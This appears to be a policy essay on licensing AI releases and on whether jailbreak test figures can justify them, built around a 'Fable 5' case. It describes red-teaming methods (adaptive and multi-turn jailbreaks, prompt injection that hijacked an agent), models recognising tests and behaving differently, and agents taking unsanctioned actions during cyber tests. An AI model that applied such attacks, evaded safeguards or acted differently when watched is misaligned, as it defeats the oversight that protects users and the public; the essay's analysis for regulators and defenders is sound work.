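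For AI, similar checks through ordinary customer accounts would catch a developer that loosened its classifiers after passing the test. They would also show whether the approval test was too predictable.

American law on children's products is meant to limit the maker's influence over testing while still using its expertise. After large recalls of toys with lead paint in 2007, Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. It requires makers and importers of products for children aged 12 or under to have samples tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission has accepted. They must repeat the testing after any change that could affect compliance, and periodically during production.

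A manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify if the Commission finds that it would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. The laboratory must have procedures that shield its results from pressure by the manufacturer. It must tell the Commission immediately of any attempt to hide or influence a result, and its staff must be able to report such attempts in confidence. Mattel, whose toys were among those recalled in 2007, was one of the first companies to get its laboratories accepted.

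An AI developer's red team could work under the same conditions, which would preserve its access and avoid handing dangerous material to outsiders. But a toy laboratory mostly takes measurements, such as the amount of lead in paint, and another laboratory can repeat them. A red team has to decide which ideas to pursue and when to stop. Managers could influence those decisions without asking anyone to change a result, by giving the team less time.

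### What CAISI and UK AISI do now

Neither of the two main government testers can approve or block a release.

The US centre, CAISI, is part of NIST in the Department of Commerce. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under the terms outlined in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, including in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models the public had not seen. Microsoft, which signed a similar agreement with UK AISI, said in a release quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*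 that rigorous testing is essential to trust in advanced AI.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This is a sensible way to find out what a model could do if misused, but it doesn't measure how hard the safeguards are to bypass. The forty evaluations therefore can't all be counted as jailbreak tests.

The centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in the autumn of 2026. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent head in early November and had stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform.

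UK AISI reports that it has tested models since 2024 in areas including computer security, chemistry and biology, autonomy and the strength of safeguards. Its work relies on voluntary commitments that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic made before an international summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* pointed out that AI safety institutes tested models rather than the products built from them. This distinction matters a great deal for jailbreaks, because the classifiers are part of the product. UK AISI's work on the final safeguards of Fable 5 suggests that it now does some testing of both models and products.

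According to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the work is meant to inform governments about risks and help developers strengthen their systems. The institute does not intend its tests to certify that a model is safe. It is not a regulator, and the developer still decides whether to release, as techUK (2024), a trade association, noted. AISI can serve both purposes well as an adviser, but developers might be less forthcoming about a model's weaknesses if it had the power to fail the model.

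Outside testers have no right to a fixed amount of time. They may get no access before release, less than a week, or more than 20 business days. UK AISI had only days to test Fable 5's final safeguards. The voluntary American scheme allows the government up to 30 days, but the public can't tell how much of that time it uses. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether a company took part. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra.

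The developer often decides whether outside test results are published. The public knows that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, because OpenAI chose to report them in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI's experts combined the flaws into an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. They had seen the product before launch but attacked it only after its release. This was a hijacking of the user's agent rather than a jailbreak by the user, but it shows what a small government team can find in a product that a developer has already judged ready.

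A government can already test a model without having the power to stop its release, and the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 without publishing a test. Compulsory testing would give the government the power to do both and, if Congress wrote the law well, require it to explain its decision.

### Whether governments have the people and the time

CAISI could not do this job with its present budget. If five developers each released four models a year and CAISI spent all its money on testing them, it would have $500,000 per model, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for their most limited kind of audit. Private testers could take on some of the work, but Gottheimer argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

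A scheme like the Common Criteria would partly solve this problem. Developers would pay licensed laboratories to carry out most of the attacks, and CAISI would write the rules, watch the tests and check the reports. Government staff with clearances could run the weapons tests, much as Cantwell's aide suggested. Belfield points out that only five to ten large companies need such close attention. Money is therefore not a serious obstacle, but skilled testers are scarce. A laboratory whose mediocre staff missed a jailbreak would give the product a certificate it didn't deserve.

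More testers would also give more people access to dangerous models. RUSI (2026), a British defence research institute, has published a matrix of the kinds of access outside evaluators may need and the risks of each. The tests can also go wrong. In July 2026 UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents across 122 runs of its cyber tests, though it identified no harm outside the tests, according to eWeek. A licensing scheme would have to set security rules for testing laboratories before sending them a model with its safeguards off.

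The delay caused by outside testing is harder to avoid. Common Criteria evaluations often take many months. The queue for US certification of encryption products grew so long that NIST began issuing interim certificates in 2024. Mark and Scher regard the mismatch between official procedure and the pace of AI as the largest obstacle to licensing models.

Hassan answers the complaint about competition by arguing that common rules keep developers from lowering their safety standards to compete with one another. If every company has to wait a month, none loses its place to a domestic rival by testing properly. This argument is convincing for American companies, but it doesn't address competition from developers abroad. President Trump also called off an early signing of his June order because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

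A deadline limits how long testing can delay a release, but its effect also depends on what happens when the tester misses it. Under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, a model goes on sale if the NSA runs out of time, so cutting the agency's staff would be a way to approve every model without an open decision to do so. If the model had to wait instead, an understaffed agency could hold up a harmless product for months. Fees that grow with the number of models submitted would reduce both risks by helping to pay for more staff.

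Not every update after release has to restart the process. Under the Common Criteria, a maker that changes a certified product submits an analysis of the change. The certification body can extend the certificate to cover a minor change and require a new evaluation for a major one. For a similar rule to work for AI, most of a developer's frequent classifier adjustments would have to count as minor.

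### When the government has interests of its own

Governments buy AI models, use them for spying and defence, and want their own companies to win. A government might therefore pass a weak model because a national champion made it, or fail a good one because officials have quarrelled with the developer. After the Fable 5 case, both possibilities seem plausible. The NSA would be a competent but awkward examiner, because it exploits software flaws in its intelligence work and also helps to defend against them.

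Recent events at CAISI make the worry more pressing. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials from the centre would move there. Critics fear that the administration could soften or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others told AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

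Under the law on children's products, a government-owned laboratory may test toys for the American market only if nobody, including any other government body, has undue influence over its results. Where practicable, manufacturers must also be free to choose a laboratory that their own government does not control. An AI testing centre that answers informally to the White House would have trouble meeting the condition on undue influence.

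An AI law could include both conditions, require the authority to publish its reasons, as the FDA does, and let developers appeal to a court, as the Senate negotiators propose. Recognition between countries would also help. If British and American laboratories used the same scoring and reached very different results on the same model, one of the two governments would have to explain its result. Governments would still have their own interests, but these measures would make those interests much easier to detect than they were in the Fable 5 case.

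## The case that no jailbreak figure can decide a release

However good the testers are, they have to stop at some point, and attackers can carry on once the model is on sale. Some people therefore think that no jailbreak result should settle a release, even one from a well-staffed government laboratory. Their argument has three steps:

1. Someone with enough time can jailbreak any model on the market.
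2. New attacks appear after release, when the deciding test is over.
3. So a figure measured before release cannot show that a dangerous ability will stay locked.

### Whether every model can be broken

The evidence for the first step is strong, since UK AISI has broken every model it tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models that anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than those that run only on the developer's servers.

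During the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic conceded that probably no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has warned that prompt injection, a related attack in which planted instructions hijack a model, may never be fully solved.

The evidence for narrow jailbreaks is much stronger than the evidence for universal ones. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, which suggests that it found none in the other two. The claim that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak for a well-defended model is still a forecast, though Anthropic agrees with it despite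 having a strong incentive to deny it.

A jailbreak would matter less if it also made the model less capable. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%. The strongest known attack on deployed classifiers barely reduced the models' performance. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on such a loss when they argue that a model is safe.

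### What happens after the test

Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable 5 in its first week. 0DIN, which collects jailbreaks and has a commercial interest in them, reports that 11 from its catalogue also worked before the shutdown cut its testing short. Those 11 weren't new, but Anthropic's testers may not have had them.

Developers also keep working after release. Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique within weeks. The second step of the argument is therefore true but less damaging than it sounds, except for models that people have downloaded.

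Fable 5's private bounty produced no jailbreaks in 2,000 submissions, but that result can't rule out a success rate of about 0.15%. If each submission had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^2,000, which drops below 5% only when p is above about 0.15%. At that rate, a million similar attempts after launch would produce about 1,500 jailbreaks. The true rate may be far lower, but the bounty was too small to show it. Real attackers also learn from one another, so the rate may not stay the same.

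Aviation authorities have the same problem with software. For a failure that could destroy an airliner, the US Federal Aviation Administration looks for a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one test rig. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that nobody could measure software reliability to that level. The authorities instead accept compliance with DO-178C, a standard that sets 71 objectives for how a manufacturer develops and verifies the most critical software.

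A manufacturer can trace each piece of flight software to a written requirement. AI developers can't simply copy this, because they train a language model and cannot trace its behaviour in that way. An authority that sets the jailbreak figure aside has to find a replacement.

### The security experts' letter

If every model can be jailbroken, finding one more jailbreak is not very informative, and an authority should ask what the attacker gains from it. This is roughly the argument of the June 2026 open letter against the Fable 5 controls. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the start-up Corridor and formerly of Facebook, organised the letter, and its signatories included security staff from Nvidia, Google and Adobe.

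They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Like Anthropic, they pointed out that models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi 2.7 could do the same kind of code review. In their view, the controls took the best tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly.

Katie Moussouris, who also signed, argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the flaw and that trying to would make the model less useful for defence, because defenders need to make the same requests. Her first claim was too strong, since Anthropic did block the technique in nearly all cases. But the new classifier interrupted more ordinary coding, much as she had predicted.

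The letter is convincing about Amazon's jailbreak, but its argument would not apply to a much worse one. Stamos himself said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models, not Fable 5, could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks. Without its safeguards, the model behind both products wrote a working Firefox exploit ten times as often as Opus 4.8. If a universal jailbreak had exposed that ability in June, the signatories could not have said that it was available elsewhere.

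The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026), expects other leading models to be at most a few months behind Anthropic's, and open models less than a year behind. He points to a Prague company that reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable security results using a smaller model with better software around it. Schneier thinks there is no foolproof way to stop people from using AI for harm, and that a ban at best delays the problem.

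### Keeping dangerous models off general sale

The same premises can support the opposite policy. If any safeguard may fail, an authority should judge the model as though the safeguard had failed. Then a model that would be unacceptable without safeguards should not be generally available, whatever its jailbreak score.

Among named advocates, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, comes closest to holding that no jailbreak figure can decide a release. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Russell wrote that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before release. According to AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026), he later argued in The Guardian that the Fable 5 affair should lead to licensing, with minimum safety standards that apply before companies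 build or release frontier systems. Developers admit they can't guarantee their safeguards will hold, so strictly requiring them to prove safety before release would keep a model like Fable 5 off general sale.

Anthropic itself followed the restrictive rule for two months. In April 2026, it judged Mythos Preview too good at finding software flaws for general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. In June, it released Fable 5 to the general public because it trusted the new safeguards, though it described the model as similarly capable.

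The Trump administration did not really hold this view. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks wanted the controls lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. He would not have offered that if he thought no patch could be relied on.

Withholding a model has drawbacks beyond the loss to defenders. *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that the company can go on using the model internally, including to build a more capable one. A ban on general sale would not stop this. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), the research organisation METR recommended earlier tests and better forecasts of ability instead of more testing just before release.

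### Looking inside the model instead

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, criticise all tests that look only at what a model does, a much wider class of evidence than jailbreak figures. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and found that many call for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during a test leaves the same record as a model that has none, so more testing of the same kind can't distinguish them.

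They would keep behavioural tests but have the law state what such tests can't establish. They also propose a trial in which developers add evidence from inside the model. A developer might claim, for example, that its model refuses detailed help with making biological weapons, and would support the claim with three things besides its refusal rate:

- a linear probe, which is a simple program that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a request is of the forbidden kind;
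- activation patching, in which researchers alter parts of that activity to find out which components the refusals depend on;
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the training produced the mechanism.

An independent verifier would set the pass marks in advance, repeat the work in a sealed computing environment and publish the outcome even if the claim failed. The probe would have to score at least 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and some patching are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but that the full set is out of reach for the largest models.

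Their argument applies to only some jailbreak results. They accept that behavioural tests can support a bounded claim about robustness, and "attackers completed 5% of these tasks in up to 400 turns" is one. The claim that no universal jailbreak exists is closer to those they reject, because it asserts an absence. But even when a model is hiding nothing, testers can miss a jailbreak, usually because they didn't think of the right attack. Evidence from inside the model helps less with that, since a probe that does well on a fixed set of requests may still miss an unfamiliar one. Fable 5's classifiers already used the model's internal activity, and UK AISI still got past them within hours.

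### What would carry the decision

Reviewers first need to know what the model can do with its safeguards off, because its jailbreak score hardly matters if it can't do anything dangerous. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing the model this way because it approximates the harm an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. A success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because testers may not bring out everything the model can do.

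If the ability is dangerous, the developer can restrict who gets it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Similarly, under American pesticide law, dealers may sell the most hazardous products only to certified applicators or people working under their supervision, however good the container is. Checking users is harder online, where accounts can be stolen or shared. Restricting access also keeps out many honest people, but it reduces how many people can try to misuse the model.

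Monitoring and repair determine how long a jailbreak remains useful. Anthropic has promised to have a team watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and to start on countermeasures immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. An authority could measure the time from report to fix. In the Amazon case, Anthropic announced the new classifier 18 days after the shutdown, though it may have finished the classifier earlier. Anthropic's 2025 report gave ten days as the upper end for many fixes. A fix that fast might interrupt an amateur who needs months of help with a pathogen, but a thief who needs one exploit would already have it.

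Defenders can make an exploit obtained through a jailbreak useless by securing the systems it targets beforehand. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August 2026, warns of a "limited window" to strengthen systems such as hospitals and water plants before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread. Some evidence suggests this can work. With early access to Mythos Preview, the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Defenses against pathogens can't be put in place as quickly, so preparation is a better argument for releasing a model that is good at hacking than for releasing one that could help with a pathogen.

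### Why the figure is still useful

Measured ability can't replace a jailbreak test, because it is a poor predictor of how well a model's safeguards work. In Davies's data, ability explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance between models (R² = 0.097). Some models went from 10 minutes to 7 hours of resistance in six months, which he attributes to engineering effort. 0DIN's counts also support this. Of the jailbreaks in its catalogue, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Some of that fall probably reflects training against known attacks, and the Fable 5 count is incomplete. Still, a regulator choosing between two equally capable models would want to know how long each takes to break.

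Without any figure, a decision also depends more on who makes it, as it did when the government shut down Fable 5. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that such unpredictability could lead developers to keep more models in-house and talk less openly to the government (Ma, 2026, *'It's not a jailbreak'*).

Aviation avoids this problem with written objectives that a manufacturer can read in advance. An AI authority could likewise publish a limit on what a model can do without safeguards, rules for checking users and a maximum repair time. It would still have to decide when a restricted model may go on general sale. Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5 in June had similar abilities and differed mainly in their safeguards. An authority that refused to consider any test of those safeguards would have had to keep both models restricted or release Fable 5 without evidence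 that its safeguards worked.

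## Does the figure measure resistance to real attackers?

An authority that considers jailbreak test results wants to know what will happen after release, when different people will attack the product for much longer. The simplest result to examine is that every attack failed, which is also the best a developer can hope for.

### What a clean result rules out

The 2,000 failed submissions to Fable 5's private bounty can't rule out a success rate of about 0.15%. In general, if n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

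An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at a rate of 0.15% succeeds at least once with a probability of about 78% (1 − 0.9985^1,000). The test has to be far larger than the attack before the bound becomes reassuring:

| Attempts in the test, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 78% |
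| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

The 78% is roughly the highest chance consistent with the test results, so the real chance is probably lower. If every success rate from 0% to 100% is considered equally likely before testing, then after 2,000 failures the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts is one in three. That is the chance for a single attacker, but a popular product may soon receive more attempts in total than its testers made. If the success rate is 3/n, where n is the number of test attempts, the next n attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, whoever makes them.

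Even this bound relies on assumptions that jailbreak tests don't meet. Attempts are not independent, because testers usually try many versions of each idea. If the 2,000 submissions contained only 50 different ideas, and all versions of an idea succeeded or failed together, the bound would be about 6%.

Successful attacks do cluster in real test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a prompt injection test in which an attacking program made 200 attempts on Mythos 5 in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.45% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, about 24 of the scenarios would have been broken at least once, but only 8 were. An attacker who targets a weak scenario will therefore succeed much more often than the average suggests, while one who targets a strong scenario may never succeed.

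The testers are also not a random sample of future attackers. Some attackers will have more time, some will have the automated tools that participants in Fable 5's bounties lacked, and some will have ideas that nobody had thought of at the time of the test.

The bound also does not account for attackers sharing jailbreaks. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak, the next person's chance of success jumps from a fraction of a percent to near certainty until the developer blocks it. For a jailbreak that is easy to copy, the average success rate matters less than how soon anyone finds it and whether they share it.

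Real attackers risk detection with every attempt and may lose their accounts long before the thousandth, while testers can usually carry on. A developer with good monitoring could therefore reasonably argue that the right-hand column of the table is too pessimistic for a lone attacker, but it would have to show how quickly its monitoring catches people.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

A test with a fixed list of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used programs that adjusted to each defence, and also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. Their adaptive attacks succeeded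 more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against two defences that work through the model's instructions and had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks. The success rate rose from 2% to 96% against a model that its makers had trained to resist such attacks. Of four separate detectors, which are similar in purpose to Fable 5's classifiers, three failed more than 90% of the time and the best failed 71%.

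These numbers don't estimate how well a commercial product would resist attack. Most of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection, although the two aimed mainly at jailbreaks did no better (98% and 100%). Nasr and colleagues mostly tested the defences one at a time and gave the attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. Anthropic's attacking program, which was also adaptive, got Fable 5 to complete only 5% of its tasks. Still, a developer that reports a rate near zero against known attacks has given almost no evidence about adaptive ones.

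An adaptive program can still miss attacks that people find. On a selected group of defences and scenarios, the search program of Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A scenario counted as broken if any of several hundred people broke it, so the human result is a fair model of attack by the public but not by a single attacker. Against one defence, the program's success rate rose from 76% to 95% when the researchers assumed an attacker who knew how the defence worked.

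Results in the Fable 5 system card show that the choice between fixed and adaptive attacks can change which model looks safer. Both of these tests concern prompt injection, and the models ran without additional safeguards:

| Model | Fixed attacks, one attempt | Fixed attacks, 100 attempts | Adaptive attacks, scenarios broken within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 0.1% | 4.8% | 8 of 40 |
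| Mythos Preview | 0.1% | 6.1% | 0 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 9.6% | 23 of 40 |

With one attempt, the three models look identical. With 100 attempts, Mythos 5 looks slightly better than Mythos Preview, but under adaptive attack it looks clearly worse. Anthropic (2026) warns that fixed sets of attacks can create a false sense of security. It also points out that its adaptive test favours the attacker, who practises on the same scenarios used in the test. This caveat is fair for prompt injection, where the attacker seldom knows the target system, but weaker for jailbreaks, because the attacker can practise on the product itself.

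### One prompt or a conversation

Many tests send the model a single prompt and grade a single answer. HarmBench and AILuminate, two widely used public benchmarks, work this way. A real attacker can reply to a refusal, and these tests don't measure how the model responds when that happens.

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared the two situations for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They used 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks spread over several turns. The single prompts succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and the longer attacks between 7.89% and 88.30%. Six of the models show how little one result predicts the other:

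| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast are nearly tied on single prompts, but over several turns one has the best result of all 15 models and the other has the worst.

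The Amazon models' results are surprising, since an attacker with more turns should do at least as well as an attacker with one. The two tests probably differ in more than the number of turns. They seem to use different requests, and Conley and Chang deliberately included many single prompts with high success rates. The gap between the columns therefore doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the filters a finished product would have, and they relied on existing judgments of whether each attack had succeeded.

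The direction of the result for most of the other models is easier to believe because it agrees with earlier work. When Cisco tested models that anyone can download, attacks over several turns succeeded 25.86% to 92.78% of the time, two to ten times the rates for single prompts, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*.

Newer models may have narrowed this gap. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions, and cites its own tests and internal and external attacks. An authority would want to see the rate for long interactions separately, because a good rate for single prompts can hide a bad rate for long interactions.

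### Tasks, budgets and judges

Two attack success rates are comparable only if both tests were designed to measure the same thing and did measure it. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a medical example. A new treatment's two-year survival rate may be higher than an old treatment's three-year rate, but that does not show the new treatment is better. Jailbreak researchers make an equivalent mistake when they compare an attack that had hundreds of tries with one that had a single try.

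Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much of a jailbreak's measured success could come from repeated tries. A published study had tested 17 jailbreak methods, and the best of them succeeded on 88% of requests against a small model, Llama 2 7B, with about 50 tries per request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model the study's 160 requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each, and succeeded on 83%. The original study had reported 31% with one try per request. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are not exactly comparable. Still, most of the jailbreak's apparent power could have come from repetition.

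The way testers count successes can reverse a result. In Anthropic's coding test, turning on additional safeguards for Mythos 5 lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Anthropic published both numbers, but a developer that published only one could have accurately reported either a small improvement or a setback.

The choice of requests matters as much. Ten of the 160 requests concerned political activities. The original study reported success rates above 80% on these for two OpenAI models, and presented this as evidence that the models broke OpenAI's own policy. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate the policy in one of the ten cases, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

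Developers also adjust their lists of test prompts. For the jailbreak test in its GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI combined known jailbreaks with harmful requests, then removed the examples on which all its models, including older ones, had been consistently safe. This makes differences between models easier to see, but the percentage then depends on how many easy examples OpenAI removed, so it doesn't measure the share of a user's attacks that would get past the model.

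The judge's errors affect the expected score, which is t × a + f × (1 − a), where a is the true success rate, t is the share of harmful answers the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two equally safe systems score 46% and 60%. The true success rate is 0.5 for both, but t and f could be 0.76 and 0.16 for the first system and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second.

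Judges' error rates do vary with the model being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often labeled one type of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. A developer could correct for this by having people check a sample of each model's answers and solving the formula for a. Few jailbreak studies report the judge's accuracy for each model, so readers usually can't make the correction.

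### When the tested model is not the product

Other results in the system card suggest that using Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5 may have made the public bounty harder to win. Anthropic gave both underlying models 61 malicious computing requests, ten times each, without the additional safeguards. Opus 4.8 refused 95.24% of the time, and Mythos 5, the model inside Fable 5, refused 90.25%, so Opus 4.8 answered about half as many requests as Mythos 5. But in a test where the model operates a computer, Mythos 5 refused slightly more often. The classifiers were probably the main obstacle in the bounty, so the difference between the models may not have mattered much, and it isn't obvious whether it made the bounty harder or easier.

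Changing one setting on a model can greatly change its test results. When Conley and Chang turned on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of attacks over several turns fell from 88.30% to 43.47%. A result for one configuration is therefore weak evidence about another, and an authority should ask for results from the exact configuration that customers will get.

### Evaluation awareness

Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concludes that models can now tell tests from real use and behave differently in each.

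Developers report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It also reported significant rates of awareness in Mythos 5, which did not always put that awareness into words. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs, according to OpenAI's November 2026 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

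After releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the system card's section on the model's own conduct. It wrote that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should take the findings on evaluation awareness into account.

None of these findings measures how much awareness changes an attack success rate, but we can calculate how large the effect could be. Suppose the model recognises the test in 41% of attempts and always refuses when it does. A measured success rate of 5% would then mean a rate of about 8.5% in the attempts it takes to be real (5% divided by 0.59). If it recognised 90% of attempts, the same 5% would mean a rate of 50%. At Astra's reported level, awareness would probably distort a jailbreak figure less than the choice between fixed and adaptive attacks does. That could change quickly if awareness keeps rising, and the reported 41.1%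 may leave out cases in which the model recognised the test but gave no sign of it.

The effect on jailbreak tests may be smaller than this, because a request for ransomware looks much the same whether a tester or a criminal sends it. Test awareness also doesn't directly affect whether the separate classifiers block a request. It might even make a model help more readily, if the model infers that nothing real is at stake. Test awareness matters most for figures that describe the model's refusals alone, such as the 91.5% that OpenAI reported for Astra.

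### Machine-measured tar in cigarettes

Some carmakers deliberately cheated on emissions tests by fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the test. But a product can also get misleadingly good results without detecting the test, as American cigarettes did for decades.

In March 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told cigarette makers that they could state their cigarettes' tar and nicotine yields, provided the numbers came from a standard test, the Cambridge Filter Method, and they made no health claims. In this test a machine takes one two-second puff of 35 millilitres every minute until the cigarette has burned down to a set length. Most health officials then believed that less tar meant less risk of lung cancer. The FTC knew that the machine did not smoke like a person, but no test at the time could reproduce human smoking, and it wanted smokers to be able to compare brands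 by a uniform method.

Measured yields then fell sharply. One reason was the ventilated filter, which has tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. Smokers often covered these holes with their fingers or lips, but the machine left them open. Smokers of low-tar brands also took bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they needed. In 2001, a scientific panel assembled by the National Cancer Institute reviewed the evidence, including deaths from diseases caused by smoking, and concluded that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had not benefited public health.

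The FTC withdrew its guidance in November 2008, after 42 years. Its Federal Register notice (2008) quotes expert testimony that the yields gave smokers no meaningful information about how much tar and nicotine they would receive or how brands compared. When it proposed the change that July, the FTC (2008) called the yields a poor basis for comparing cigarettes, which was the limited purpose it had given the test. The withdrawal did not forbid companies to publish yields, but FTC officials told advertisers to stop using terms that suggested the agency endorsed any particular method.

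The four major American cigarette makers opposed the withdrawal. Most of them argued that a uniform test was in the public interest, and one warned that without it each company would choose its own method and confuse consumers further. The case for an early, imperfect standard for jailbreak tests is similar. But the history of tar testing is a strong objection to a standard made up of fixed attacks. The official test made tar numbers easier to trust, and smokers who trusted them could switch to a low-tar brand instead of quitting. An authority that approved models based on a fixed list of jailbreaks could similarly mislead hospitals and other potential victims.

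The FTC also took a long time to withdraw the test after the problem was known. The FTC and a member of Congress asked for an expert review in 1994. In 1997 the FTC proposed changes, but the cigarette companies wanted to keep the existing method, and public health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader review. An authority that adopts a jailbreak test should probably set an expiry date at the start, because people who rely on the test will resist changing it later.

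The cigarette case counts heavily against fixed tests but much less against adaptive ones. Smokers offset nearly all of the improvement the machine had measured, whereas AI safeguards do seem to have improved against attackers who adapt, since Anthropic's program completed 57% of its tasks on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5.

### What a figure can still show

A large difference between two models tested in the same way is hard to explain as error. Testers need only a dozen or so tasks per model to tell a 57% success rate from a 5% one, but about 1,500 to tell 5% from 3% reliably. That is a good reason to ignore the small gaps between models that often appear in system cards.

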